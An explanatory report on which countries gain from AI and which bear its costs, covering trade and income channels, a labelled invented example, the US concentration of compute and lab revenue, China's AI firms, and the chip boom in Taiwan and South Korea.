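# Which Countries Gain from AI and Which Bear the Costs of the Transition

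## How AI can enrich one country and cost another

Artificial intelligence (AI) can shift income between countries because the countries that build it are often not the ones whose workers it replaces. Suppose a bank in Ohio pays a firm in Manila to answer its customers' calls. The bank ends the contract and buys an AI system instead, which a company in California built and runs on chips from Taiwan. The bank's costs fall, and the Californian company and the Taiwanese chipmaker gain income. The call agents in Manila look for other work, and the Philippines earns less from abroad.

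People often make two claims together about cases like this. One is that AI's gains are concentrated, with most of the extra income going to the few countries that own the AI companies, computing power and chip plants. The other is that the costs are exported, with the losses falling on workers, firms and governments elsewhere. *The Algorithm Divide* (2026), a short opinion article by Tshilidzi Marwala for the United Nations University, makes both claims but gives no estimates. It lists call-centre work in India, the Philippines and Kenya among the exports that AI is automating.

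The gains can be concentrated without the costs being exported, and the reverse is also possible. If the bank's call agents had worked in Cleveland, the Californian company would earn the same profit, but the job losses would stay in the United States. If instead many rival companies in many countries sold the system for barely more than it costs to run, the savings would spread among buyers everywhere, but Manila would still lose the contract.

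International bodies disagree about the likely outcome. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the steam engine, which helped turn a world with almost no income gap between regions in 1800 into a very unequal one by 1900. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) is far more hopeful. It argues that AI could let poorer countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided their governments quickly close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions.

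### Terms

In the Ohio contract, the Manila firm sold a service export, meaning a service for a customer in another country. The bank was offshoring, or moving work to a lower-wage country. Because it paid an outside firm to run the task, it was also buying business process outsourcing (BPO). If the bank had opened and staffed its own office in Manila, that office would be called a global capability centre. The Philippine industry calls its whole outsourcing sector IT-BPM, for information technology and business process management.

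A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable AI models. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run the models. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the very large cloud companies known as hyperscalers, own most of it.

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures production within a country, whoever owns the producer. National income measures what the country's residents earn, including their profits from abroad and excluding profits that go to foreigners. A Californian company's data centre in a poorer country adds to the host's GDP, but it adds to the host's national income only through local rent, wages, electricity bills and tax. *What will AI do to global inequality*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that leases and electricity bills stay much the same however valuable AI becomes,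 while the larger profits on chips and models go to owners abroad.

Exposure is the share of jobs or tasks that AI could do or help with, and adoption is the share of people or firms that use it. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates exposure for 141 countries by averaging occupation scores, weighted by the number of people in each occupation. Scores range from 0.14 in Burundi, a country of subsistence farmers, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, with its banks and insurers. Richer countries score higher because more of their people do office and professional work, which makes up 61 percent of employment in the United States and 14 percent in India. More exposed countries also have higher adoption, but the exposure score added almost nothing to a prediction of adoption that already accounted for national income and the white-collar share of jobs.

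A high AI exposure score does not necessarily mean a country will lose jobs, since AI may speed up a job as well as replace it. A low score can also be misleading. India's software and call-centre staff are a small part of a very large workforce, so harm to their industry would barely affect a national average.

Transition cost is the loss to workers, firms and governments while an economy adjusts to a new technology, including lost wages, unemployment, retraining expenses and lower tax revenue. It is easiest to see in a trade shock, a large, fast change in foreign competition or demand that hits some places and industries much harder than others. Paul Samuelson's *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004) distinguishes this cost from losses that outlast the adjustment. His New York bank used to pay young people in South Dakota to answer calls about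 his credit card, then moved the calls to Bombay. He showed that such a change could lower American income permanently, even after every displaced worker had found another job, because the new jobs could pay less in real terms.

### Five channels

AI moves income between countries through five main channels. They operate together, and a country can gain through one while it loses through another.

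A country can become more productive by using AI, even if it builds no models. In a study that Murugan and colleagues cite, agents at a large call centre resolved 15 percent more issues an hour once they had a generative AI tool, and the least experienced improved most. According to Microsoft figures in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026), the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the heaviest users of generative AI in late 2025, while the United States ranked twenty-fourth. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) also bases its optimism on countries using AI, provided they adapt the tools to their own languages and institutions.

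Higher output per hour does not guarantee higher income. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, describes an accounting firm that hands its routine work to a foreign AI agent. The firm serves more clients per paid hour, but part of what those clients pay now goes abroad. In his model, once wages have fallen as low as workers will accept, using foreign agents for more domestic services always lowers the country's income if the agents' costs stay the same. The replaced hours of work no longer earn wages, and the country needs foreign currency to pay the agents' fees. Exporters that adopt agents are in a better position because lower costs let them sell more abroad, which helps pay those fees. Consumption can rise even while income falls if local services become cheap enough.

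**The income of those who make and own AI** depends on competition. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) treats AI as an input that a small country imports. If all the country's goods trade at fixed world prices, cheaper AI raises national income. It can lower national income when the industries that adopt AI sell only at home and the foreign supplier has market power. The supplier can then raise its fees until firms are only just willing to adopt. Consumers see little of the savings, the fees leave the country, and displaced workers push down wages in the jobs that remain. With enough rival suppliers, AI prices fall towards running costs and users keep the savings.

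*What will AI do to global inequality* presents a model in which AI widens the income gap between two regions without making the poorer one any poorer. The model divides the world into a North with many educated workers and a South with few, and AI replaces educated labour. Wages in the two regions converge because the skill that made the North richer is no longer scarce. Incomes still diverge because the model assumes that the North owns 80 percent of AI profits. The South would need to own about two thirds of them to stop the gap from growing, but it now holds a low single-digit percentage of the world's AI capital. The model is crude because it attributes the whole income gap between countries to education, which accounts for roughly half of it, and assumes that competition does not reduce AI profits.

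**Cheaper imports.** Everyone who buys the work pays less for it, including buyers in countries with no AI industry. The gain can be large. In Samuelson's example with two countries and two goods, American income per head doubles when Chinese workers become four times as productive at the good China already exports, because Americans pay less for their imports.

**Lost export sales and lower export prices.** The same fall in price hurts whoever used to sell the work. Economists track this with the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to the price of its imports. In another of Samuelson's examples, China doubles its productivity in a good that both countries had been making. World income rises by 19 percent, but American income falls by 21 percent.

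Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, apply the idea to automation. A poor country exports goods that take a lot of labour, and rich countries combine them with capital. World output is Y = K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of income. Automation raises α. Output grows, which lifts wages, and labour's share shrinks, which lowers them. The net effect on the wage has the same sign as

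(1 − α) × ln(K/L) − 1.

Firms adopt the technology as soon as K/L passes 1 in the model's units, but if α is one third, the wage rises only when K/L is above about 4.5. Between those values, the world becomes richer and the labour-exporting country becomes poorer in absolute terms.

This is a short-run result. Higher returns lead owners to build more capital, and in the version with only capital and labour, workers usually end up better off. If production also needs land or another resource in fixed supply, workers can be permanently worse off. Adopting AI may not protect an exporter either, because Athey and Scott Morton note that adoption everywhere may push down the world price of what it sells. They name call-centre outsourcing as a trade that may shrink materially.

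**Investment.** AI can also shift investment between countries, apart from any trade in goods or services. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models robots that replace workers. In the model, richer countries use more robots from the start because their wages are higher. Investment flows towards them, and GDP in the poorer country falls for a time.

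Many families live on remittances, the money that migrants send home, but national accounts treat most of it as a transfer between households and leave it out of national income. Tajikistan received remittances worth 47.9 percent of its GDP in 2024, most of them from Russia. Its own AI exposure score is low, at 0.222. When Murugan and colleagues counted the exposure of the countries where its migrants work, the score rose to 0.300, about the level of a country in the top quarter. Scores rose for 18 of the 19 countries where remittances exceed a tenth of GDP. These scores measure exposure and are not evidence that remittances have fallen.

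### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A buyer pays a worker abroad 1,000 dollars a month, then switches to an AI system that does the same work for 300 dollars. Of that 300, 200 covers resources such as electricity and wear on chips, and 100 is profit. The displaced worker's next job pays 400. The buyer gains 700, the AI's owner gains 100 and the worker loses 600, so the world gains 200.

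Now let the next job pay some other wage, w. The world's gain is

700 + 100 − (1,000 − w) = w − 200.

The old price of 1,000 doesn't affect the world's gain, because the buyer gets the same service either way. The world now uses 200 dollars of resources to produce that service and gains whatever the worker produces elsewhere. If the worker's next job pays 200, the world is no better off. If the worker finds no work, the world loses 200 a month, while the buyer and the AI's owner are together still 800 ahead. The buyer compares 300 with 1,000 and has no reason to consider w.

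| AI price | Worker's next wage | Buyer | AI owner | Worker | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 400 | +700 | +100 | −600 | +200 |
| 300 | 200 | +700 | +100 | −800 | 0 |
| 300 | no work | +700 | +100 | −1,000 | −200 |
| 900 | 400 | +100 | +700 | −600 | +200 |

The last row shows that the price of AI doesn't change the world's total, but it does determine how the gain is split between the buyer and the owner, and so between their countries. If the buyer is in Ohio, the owner in California and the worker in Manila, the United States gains 800 and the Philippines loses 600. If the buyer is in Germany instead, Germany gains 700 and the United States 100, and the Philippines still loses 600.

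Suppose instead that buyer and worker live in one country and the AI comes from abroad. That country's gain is w minus the price of the AI. At a price of 300 dollars it gains 100, and at 900 it loses 500. Levy Yeyati studies a fuller version of this case, using Brazil's national accounts as a reference. If foreign suppliers keep more than about 15 percent of the cost saving, further use of their agents in local services lowers Brazilian value added at constant prices, however cheap the agents are to run. For exporting industries the threshold is about 66 percent. In the invented example, the supplier charging 300 dollars keeps 100 of the 800 dollars saved, or 12.5 percent. Real suppliers' shares are unknown, and Levy Yeyati, lacking data on them, tested a range of values.

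The example treats the whole 1,000 dollars as the worker's wage, but an outsourcing firm, its landlord and the tax office would take part of it and lose too. It gives no value to time out of work, which someone might spend caring for a child. It also assumes that the buyer orders no more of the service once it is cheaper.

### Compensation across a border

In the example's first case, the buyer and the AI's owner could pay the worker 600 dollars a month and still have 200 left between them. Economists often defend trade and new technology by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers in this way, so everyone could be better off.

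Within one country, a government can tax the winners and pay the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that it can do so with little harm to the economy, because the winners did nothing to earn part of their gain. The Philippine government, however, cannot tax a bank in Ohio on the money it saves, or a Californian company on what it charges that bank. It can help the call agents only by taxing other Filipinos, whose combined income has just fallen. The United States government can tax both winners, but it answers to American voters. No world body could make the transfer, and Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that governments would find the political will for it even if one existed.

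Samuelson distrusted the argument even where winners and losers share a government. Writing about Americans, who can vote for payments to the losers, he asked why anyone should accept it without evidence that the payments had been made or ever would be. Ohio and Manila have no common election in which losers could vote for such payments. Benefit sharing refers to arrangements that would give countries without frontier labs part of AI's gains, as money, equity, compute or access to models.

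Samuelson himself gave a better reply than the promise of compensation. Some inventions abroad hurt a country and others help it, and over a long enough run of both, open trade may still leave each country better off than the tariffs its lobbyists would write. For the Philippines, that depends on whether it gains more from the things AI makes cheaper to buy than it loses from the work it can no longer sell.

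## AI companies, computing power and profits in the United States

The real market looks much like the earlier example, in which an Ohio bank bought its AI system from a Californian company. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The American share is still growing and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, as 何 (2026) reported for a Taiwanese news site in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

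These figures show where the chips went but not who earns money from them, because a chip's owner, designer and user may all be in other countries.

### Counting chips

Companies rarely publish where their chips are, so Epoch AI works from customs records. Packaging, a late factory stage that joins the processor to its memory, takes place in Taiwan for nearly all advanced AI chips, so customs offices record the chips when they are shipped to the United States or China. Epoch AI then adds the chips that countries make at home, which matters most for China, and converts the total into computing power.

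China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number but only 10 percent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips and because American export controls limit what it can buy. On those figures, the average AI chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

Raw trade figures would give a poor estimate. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) found that reported chip imports and home production together account for only about half of the chips the United States uses. Many of the rest arrive inside servers, phones and cars. Smuggling adds another error. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by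 the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of all China's compute. If the 10 percent figure for China missed all of those chips, its true share would be about 15 percent.

The five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to a separate Epoch AI dataset on ownership. The dataset covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei and compares them by their top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which is only a rough guide to how useful a chip is. The 71 percent is close to the American share of 72 percent only by coincidence, because the five companies own data centres abroad and other American companies own large ones at home, such as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

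Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that only three of the 60 largest AI data centres, including sites still under construction, are in China. An Oxford University census found 132 cloud regions with AI chips in 33 countries. A cloud region is a group of data centres that a cloud company offers its customers as one location. The census makes AI compute look far more widely spread, but it counts a small region in one country the same as a huge one in Virginia.

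| Measure | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip imports plus home production, since 2022 | United States 72%, China about 10% | Who owns and uses the chips, and some smuggling |
| Ownership, end of 2025 | Five hyperscalers 71% | Where the chips are, and smuggled chips |
| Largest data centres, July 2026 | Three of the top 60 in China | Smaller sites, which hold most of the world's AI compute |
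| Cloud regions with AI chips | 132 regions in 33 countries | The size of each region, and private data centres |
| AI supercomputers, early 2025 | United States 75%, China 15% | Customers who rent the machines from abroad |

The last row comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which found that Britain, Germany and Japan, once leaders in supercomputing, had marginal shares.

None of these measures shows who uses the compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Epoch AI also finds that these developers use less than half of all AI compute. Hyperscalers rent some of the rest to other customers and use some for their own products, such as the AI features in Google search.

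### Location, ownership and chips

A country's position in AI depends on where the compute is located, who owns it and whose chips it uses. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) similarly distinguish between where a firm has its headquarters and where it produces. They divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from raw materials to finished models. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own firms and four on its territory, including plants that assemble and test chips for other companies. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its profits belong to Google's American parent company.

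In May 2025 OpenAI and G42, an Emirati technology company, announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build it, OpenAI and Oracle would run it, and Nvidia would supply the chips. The United Arab Emirates would host the computing power and earn a return on the building, while American companies would earn the profit on the chips and the models.

A country that hosts a data centre but owns no part of it gets much less. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about 38 billion dollars to build and equip but only 0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. After construction, that 0.9 billion is roughly the most the local economy can earn from it each year before tax, and some of that goes abroad too.

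AI revenue is many times larger than the local cost of running the data centres. Anthropic, the American lab that makes the Claude models, took in 17 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, or 68 billion at an annual rate. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put its capacity at five or six gigawatts by the end of the year, which implies annual revenue of 11 to 14 billion dollars per gigawatt. This estimate is rough, and data centres used for training bring in no sales directly, but local operating costs are less than a tenth of the revenue.

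Gulf states also try to earn from AI by investing in it, which does not require a data centre at home. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that the war in Iran could disrupt those investments.

### Where a dollar goes

Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 reported an operating loss of 567 million dollars on 17 billion dollars of revenue, so the company spent about 1.03 dollars for every dollar it took in. Epoch AI estimates that nearly 10 billion dollars went on compute and infrastructure, or 59 cents per dollar of revenue. The remaining 44 cents of spending paid for staff, sales and everything else.

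The 59 cents go mostly to other companies. Cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. They also take a share of sales. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that OpenAI must pay Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue through 2030 and that Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google.

Servers make up about 60 percent of the cost of owning a large AI data centre, so if the cloud company made no profit, it would spend 35 of the 59 cents on them. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, kept about three quarters of its sales as gross profit in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. If all 35 cents went to Nvidia at that margin, it would keep 26 cents and pay 9 to its manufacturers and suppliers. More than half of those 9 cents would pay for memory, which Epoch AI estimates at 63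 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components.

| Where the money goes | Cents per dollar of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| Staff, sales and other costs of the lab | 44 |
| Buildings, power and other data-centre costs | 24 |
| Chip designer's gross profit | 26 |
| Chip manufacturers and parts suppliers | 9 |
| Total | 103 |

The table almost certainly gives the chip designer too much, because cloud companies make a profit and servers contain parts that Nvidia doesn't sell. Amazon and Google also design chips of their own, which Anthropic uses, and so keep the designer's margin. These corrections move money from one American company to another. The income that clearly leaves the country goes to the manufacturers, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea. AI chips already bring in about a third of the revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them (Morgan 2026, *AI Chips Drive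 Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*).

Four or five buyers account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre sales, according to company statements collected by Epoch AI (2026). The AI labs employ few people relative to their revenue, so little of that income reaches American workers through jobs at the labs. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated revenue per employee at about 14 million dollars for Anthropic and 6.5 million for OpenAI, higher than at any technology company among the world's 2,000 largest listed companies.

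### Investment and share value

Anthropic's finances have improved quickly. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent about $9.7 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $4.5 billion. Running the models for customers cost $2.7 billion, and training new ones cost $4.1 billion. By the second quarter of 2026 it had an operating profit, but it fell back into loss in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for compute.

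Investors expect AI companies to earn far more than they do now. Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day of trading worth about 1.75 trillion dollars, roughly 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45 percent above it.

A rise in a company's share price does not count as national income. The American owners of Anthropic became much richer in November, and they can sell shares and spend the money. But the country's measured income will rise only when the company pays higher wages or earns the profits investors expect. The same is true of OpenAI. The Decoder reported that the two labs together were losing more than 30 billion dollars a year, mostly because of training costs.

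The labs' spending is already income for their suppliers. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest 50 billion dollars in American compute, when its annual revenue was running below 9 billion. Epoch AI later traced nearly 50 billion dollars of debt to the project. The November filing lists about 895 billion dollars of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can meet these commitments if its sales keep growing as they have, but if sales stall, its shareholders and lenders will bear much of the loss, along with the companies that built data centres for it.

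In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the hyperscalers' combined capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Some of that spending, such as construction and chip design, counts as American output. Spending on foreign-made hardware raises American investment and imports by the same amount, so it adds nothing to GDP.

How much of the eventual profit stays in the United States depends partly on who owns the shares. Foreigners held a little under a fifth of all American corporate equity in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's accounts. If they own AI companies in the same proportion, more than 80 cents of each dollar of profit goes to American owners. The American share could be higher or lower for AI, since foreign funds hold many of the large listed technology companies but founders and employees hold big stakes in the labs. Anthropic's backers in its September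 2025 funding round included Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, the Qatar Investment Authority and a Canadian teachers' pension fund. Countries like these can own part of AI's profits without hosting a frontier lab, but they are already rich, so their stakes do not raise the poorer regions' share.

The location of customers also matters, because a sale to a German company brings income into the United States, while a sale to an American one mostly moves income between Americans. In September 2025 Anthropic said that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. But use is a weak guide to revenue, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and many consumers pay nothing.

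### China

China is the only country besides the United States with a full set of AI companies, from chip designers to model developers, but it earns much less from them. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms bring in about 10 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. OpenAI's revenue was running at over 40 billion dollars a year by late August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's was running at 65 billion in July, according to a Bloomberg figure cited by Evli, a Finnish asset manager. On these figures, the six Chinese firms would together bring in about 10 billion dollars a year.

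Evli's own comparison gives a ratio nearer 1 percent because it covers only DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, three developers with revenue of around a billion dollars. The larger estimate covers more firms and includes money that AI brings in through cloud services and advertising. The difference reflects the Chinese market, where developers give away many of their models. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* explains that most of the revenue then goes to whoever runs them. Alibaba's cloud service, for example, offers models from several rival developers and charges for the computing, storage and network access that customers use. Few developers can sustain a profit by selling model access alone.

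The United States has a wide lead over China in AI hardware. Chinese-made chips now account for more than half of China's AI chip market, but Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

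On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to fourteen months. China has stayed within about a year of the best American models despite having a seventh as much new compute and earning a small fraction of the money.

Fortune (2026), in a June commentary, attributes Chinese companies' different strategy to tighter capital, less access to advanced chips and a smaller pool of profits at home. These companies have responded with open models, low prices and a push to sell abroad. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises the United States Congress on China, describes the aim as spreading AI as widely as possible through the economy instead of winning with a single breakthrough model. If that works, much of China's gain will be higher productivity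 in its factories and offices, which comparisons of AI revenue don't measure.

### Cheap models and the users' share

The low prices of open-weight models are the best reason to doubt that the owners of AI will keep most of its value. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so any company with suitable chips can run a model and sell access to it, and the price tends to fall towards running costs. Evli notes that Chinese models get heavy traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, and attributes their small revenue to low prices and fierce competition. If so, revenue is a poor measure of the value they create.

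Some American businesses have started to consider open and Chinese models. Among AI-buying customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, the share paying for platforms that serve these models rose from 4.5 percent in January 2026 to 6.1 percent in July, Fortune (2026) reported. The figure counts businesses rather than dollars, so it could overstate the shift if most of them are only experimenting. It also leaves out companies that download a model and run it on their own machines.

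So far the labs have kept growing anyway. OpenAI tripled its revenue in the year to August 2026, and Anthropic more than tripled its own in the first quarter alone. Customers seem willing to pay a lot for a lead of a few months. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on a test of cyber skills, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

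How much of AI's value passes to users depends on whether year-old models are good enough for their work. A software company competing on speed may always want the newest model, but a bank automating routine calls may find that an older, free model handles them well and have no reason to pay a frontier lab's prices. The office work that poorer countries sell abroad includes many such routine tasks, so the cheapest models could matter more there than the best ones.

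Competition between labs can also lower prices only so far. In 2025 Anthropic's gross margin was about 40 percent, so about 60 cents of each dollar of revenue went to running the models for customers. A rival with the same costs could have charged up to 40 cents less per dollar. The other 60 cents included the profits of the cloud company and the chip designer, which competition between labs does not reduce. More efficient models can lower costs further because they need less computing for each answer.

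Free models still need chips to run. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American chips and cloud services give Chinese developers a platform for expansion. A bank that replaces Claude with a free Chinese model in a Virginia data centre stops paying Anthropic, but it still pays the cloud company, which still buys its chips from Nvidia.

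## Chip suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea

TSMC makes most AI processors in Taiwan, and the South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix make most of the memory used with them. Neither country has a leading frontier lab, but AI has raised both countries' incomes far more than forecasters expected a year ago.

Taiwan's economy grew 8.63 percent in 2025, its fastest pace in 15 years, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's GDP growth forecast raised to 7.71% for 2026* (2026). The statistics office now expects growth of 13.28 percent in 2026, which would be the fastest since 1978, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026).

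South Korea's boom started later. In November 2025 the Bank of Korea still put that year's growth at 1.0 percent (The Asia Business Daily, *1.0% Growth This Year, 1.8% Next Year, 1.9% in 2027*). It now forecasts 3.9 percent for 2026 and 4.1 percent for 2027 (Lee 2026, *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%*). Exports for the year have passed a trillion dollars for the first time (구 2026, *한은, 수출 1조달러 달성에 올해 성장률 3.9%·내년 4.1%로 대폭 상향*).

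| | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2025 | 8.63% | 1.0% (central bank estimate, November 2025) |
| Growth in 2026 (forecast) | 13.28% | 3.9% |
| Growth in 2027 (forecast) | 6.51% | 4.1% |
| Goods exports in 2026 | $938.6 billion (forecast) | over $1 trillion |
| Growth in household spending, 2026 (forecast) | 4.74% | 1.8% |

The change is clearest in Korea's current account, which is the balance of its trade in goods and services plus its net income from abroad. Korea had a surplus of 123 billion dollars in all of 2025 and 341 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and the central bank expects more than 450 billion for the full year, according to The Korea Times' *Korea posts record high current account surplus of over $60 bil* (2026). In February the bank had forecast 170 billion (Financial News, 2026). A surplus of 450 billion dollars would be at least 17 percent of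 Korea's national income.

### Higher prices and higher output

Korea's real growth rate looks modest beside Taiwan's partly because it leaves out much of what Korea has gained from higher memory chip prices. Statisticians measure real growth by valuing each year's output at the previous year's prices, so a chip that doubles in price adds nothing to growth. But Korea can buy twice as much abroad with the money from that chip, which is a gain in its terms of trade. A country that exports call-centre services has a terms-of-trade loss when AI pushes down the price of that work.

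The Bank of Korea attributes Korea's huge goods trade surplus to the surge in chip prices caused by AI investment, according to 홍 (2026), in *한은 "올해·내년 성장률, 전망 상당폭 웃돌 것⋯물가도 전망 상회"*. Makers of computers, electronics and optical equipment, a group that includes the chip companies, produced 7.5 percent of Korea's GDP on average from 2022 to 2025. In the first half of 2026 they produced 20.7 percent, as 이 (2026) reported in *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체' [종합]*. Both shares use current prices. In money terms, if the rest of the economy had stayed the same size, this jump would mean that GDP had grown by about 17 percent.

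### How much of the growth comes from AI

Forecast revisions give a rough estimate of how much AI demand adds to growth. In November 2025 Taiwan's statistics office expected the economy to grow by 3.54 percent in 2026. A year later it expected 13.28 percent and cited spending on AI infrastructure as the main reason. If AI demand explains the whole revision, it accounts for 9.7 percentage points, or about three quarters, of the forecast growth. The Bank of Korea's forecast for 2026 rose from 1.8 to 3.9 percent over the same year, so the same method gives 2.1 points, or just over half.

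These estimates could be too high or too low. They miss the AI demand already included in the earlier forecasts. Taiwan's office also credited some of its revision to the end of uncertainty over American tariffs, which is unrelated to AI. The Asia Business Daily's *If Semiconductor Export Volume Rises Over 20%, Growth Above 3% Possible* reported in May that Korea's chip sales had to offset the economic damage from the war in the Middle East. AI's contribution there was therefore probably larger than 2.1 points.

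*The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a note for the US Federal Reserve by de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), covers only servers, graphics cards and their parts. World trade in these goods reached 272 billion dollars in the first half of 2025, 65 percent more than a year earlier. Taiwan's sales of them to the United States equalled about 14 percent of its GDP in the second quarter of 2025. A year earlier the figure was about 6 percent, according to the note's data file, *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data*.

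Taiwan's AI exports to all destinations rose by almost 10 percent of GDP in 2025, while the whole economy grew by only 8.63 percent. Much of the extra export revenue must therefore have paid for imported parts, such as Korean memory, or replaced revenue from other production. Export totals measure the value of the hardware a country ships, which can be much larger than its income from that hardware.

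### Assembly in poorer countries

The gap between exports and income is widest for countries that assemble hardware. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* lists about 100 "AI-enabling" products, from raw silicon to finished servers. These products rose from about 13 percent of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17 percent in 2025. Low- and middle-income countries supply about a third of these exports, led by China, then Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. Many of these products also go into ordinary electronics. Under the Federal Reserve's narrower definition, AI goods made up only about 2 percent of world trade in 2025, and low- and middle-income countries accounted for 39 percent of that trade.

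Mexico's export figures overstate what it earns from AI hardware. It buys the hardware, much of it from Taiwan, assembles it and ships most of the output to the United States. Its imports of AI hardware rose from 4.7 billion dollars in the second quarter of 2024 to 11 billion a year later, and its exports also more than doubled as a share of GDP. In a hypothetical example, a Mexican plant buys parts for 94 dollars and sells the finished server for 100. Customs officers record 100 dollars of exports, but Mexico has earned at most 6. If a Taiwanese company owns the plant, part of the 6 goes to Taiwan as profit.

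Assembly earns little because many companies can do it, so customers can switch to whoever charges least. Few companies can design a leading AI chip, and very few can manufacture one, because that takes very expensive plants and years of accumulated know-how. The World Bank notes that the most valuable stages are confined to a few countries because they rely heavily on capital, research and specialised skills. Assembly does have the advantage for poorer countries of employing people without a degree. Medium-skill work makes up a larger share of job advertisements along the AI supply chain in developing countries outside China than in rich countries.

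American trade policy has favoured all these exporters. Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, found that AI-related goods faced an effective tariff of 4.5 percent in 2025, compared with 12.1 percent for other goods, as the bank reported in *Much more than microchips*. Exemptions covered about 69 percent of AI-related imports. Waugh calculates that the American goods trade deficit would have been about 200 billion dollars smaller that year without the AI boom, as Axios reported in *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026).

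### Who gains inside the supplier countries

Bank of Korea governor Shin Hyun-song estimates that Korean chip companies will make close to 700 trillion won ($520 billion) of operating profit in 2026. That is more than a fifth of national income. Shin told reporters that the money would reach the rest of the economy through corporate taxes, dividends and investment.

Most households have yet to benefit from the chip boom. Lee reports that consumer spending fell by 0.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, its first fall in nearly four years, while the economy grew by 1 percent. Employment has improved only a little, according to 김 (2026), in *한은, 올해 경제성장률 3.9%로 상향···반도체 호황에 '깜짝 전망'*. The Bank of Korea expects the benefits to spread from early 2027, as chip companies invest more and pay bonuses and the government spends more, according to 이데일리's *한은 "반도체 호황 파급효과 내년 1분기부터 뚜렷해질 것"* (2026). On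 that timetable, the chip companies' shareholders gain first, then their staff, then everyone else.

The chip boom is also helping to raise borrowing costs for people outside the industry. The central bank has raised its interest rate three times since July, to 3.25 percent, because it expects inflation to stay above its target. 홍 reports that higher chip prices are one of the causes, along with oil and stronger demand. A restaurant owner with a bank loan pays more interest partly because of a boom that has brought in few extra customers. Two of the bank's seven board members voted against the latest increase.

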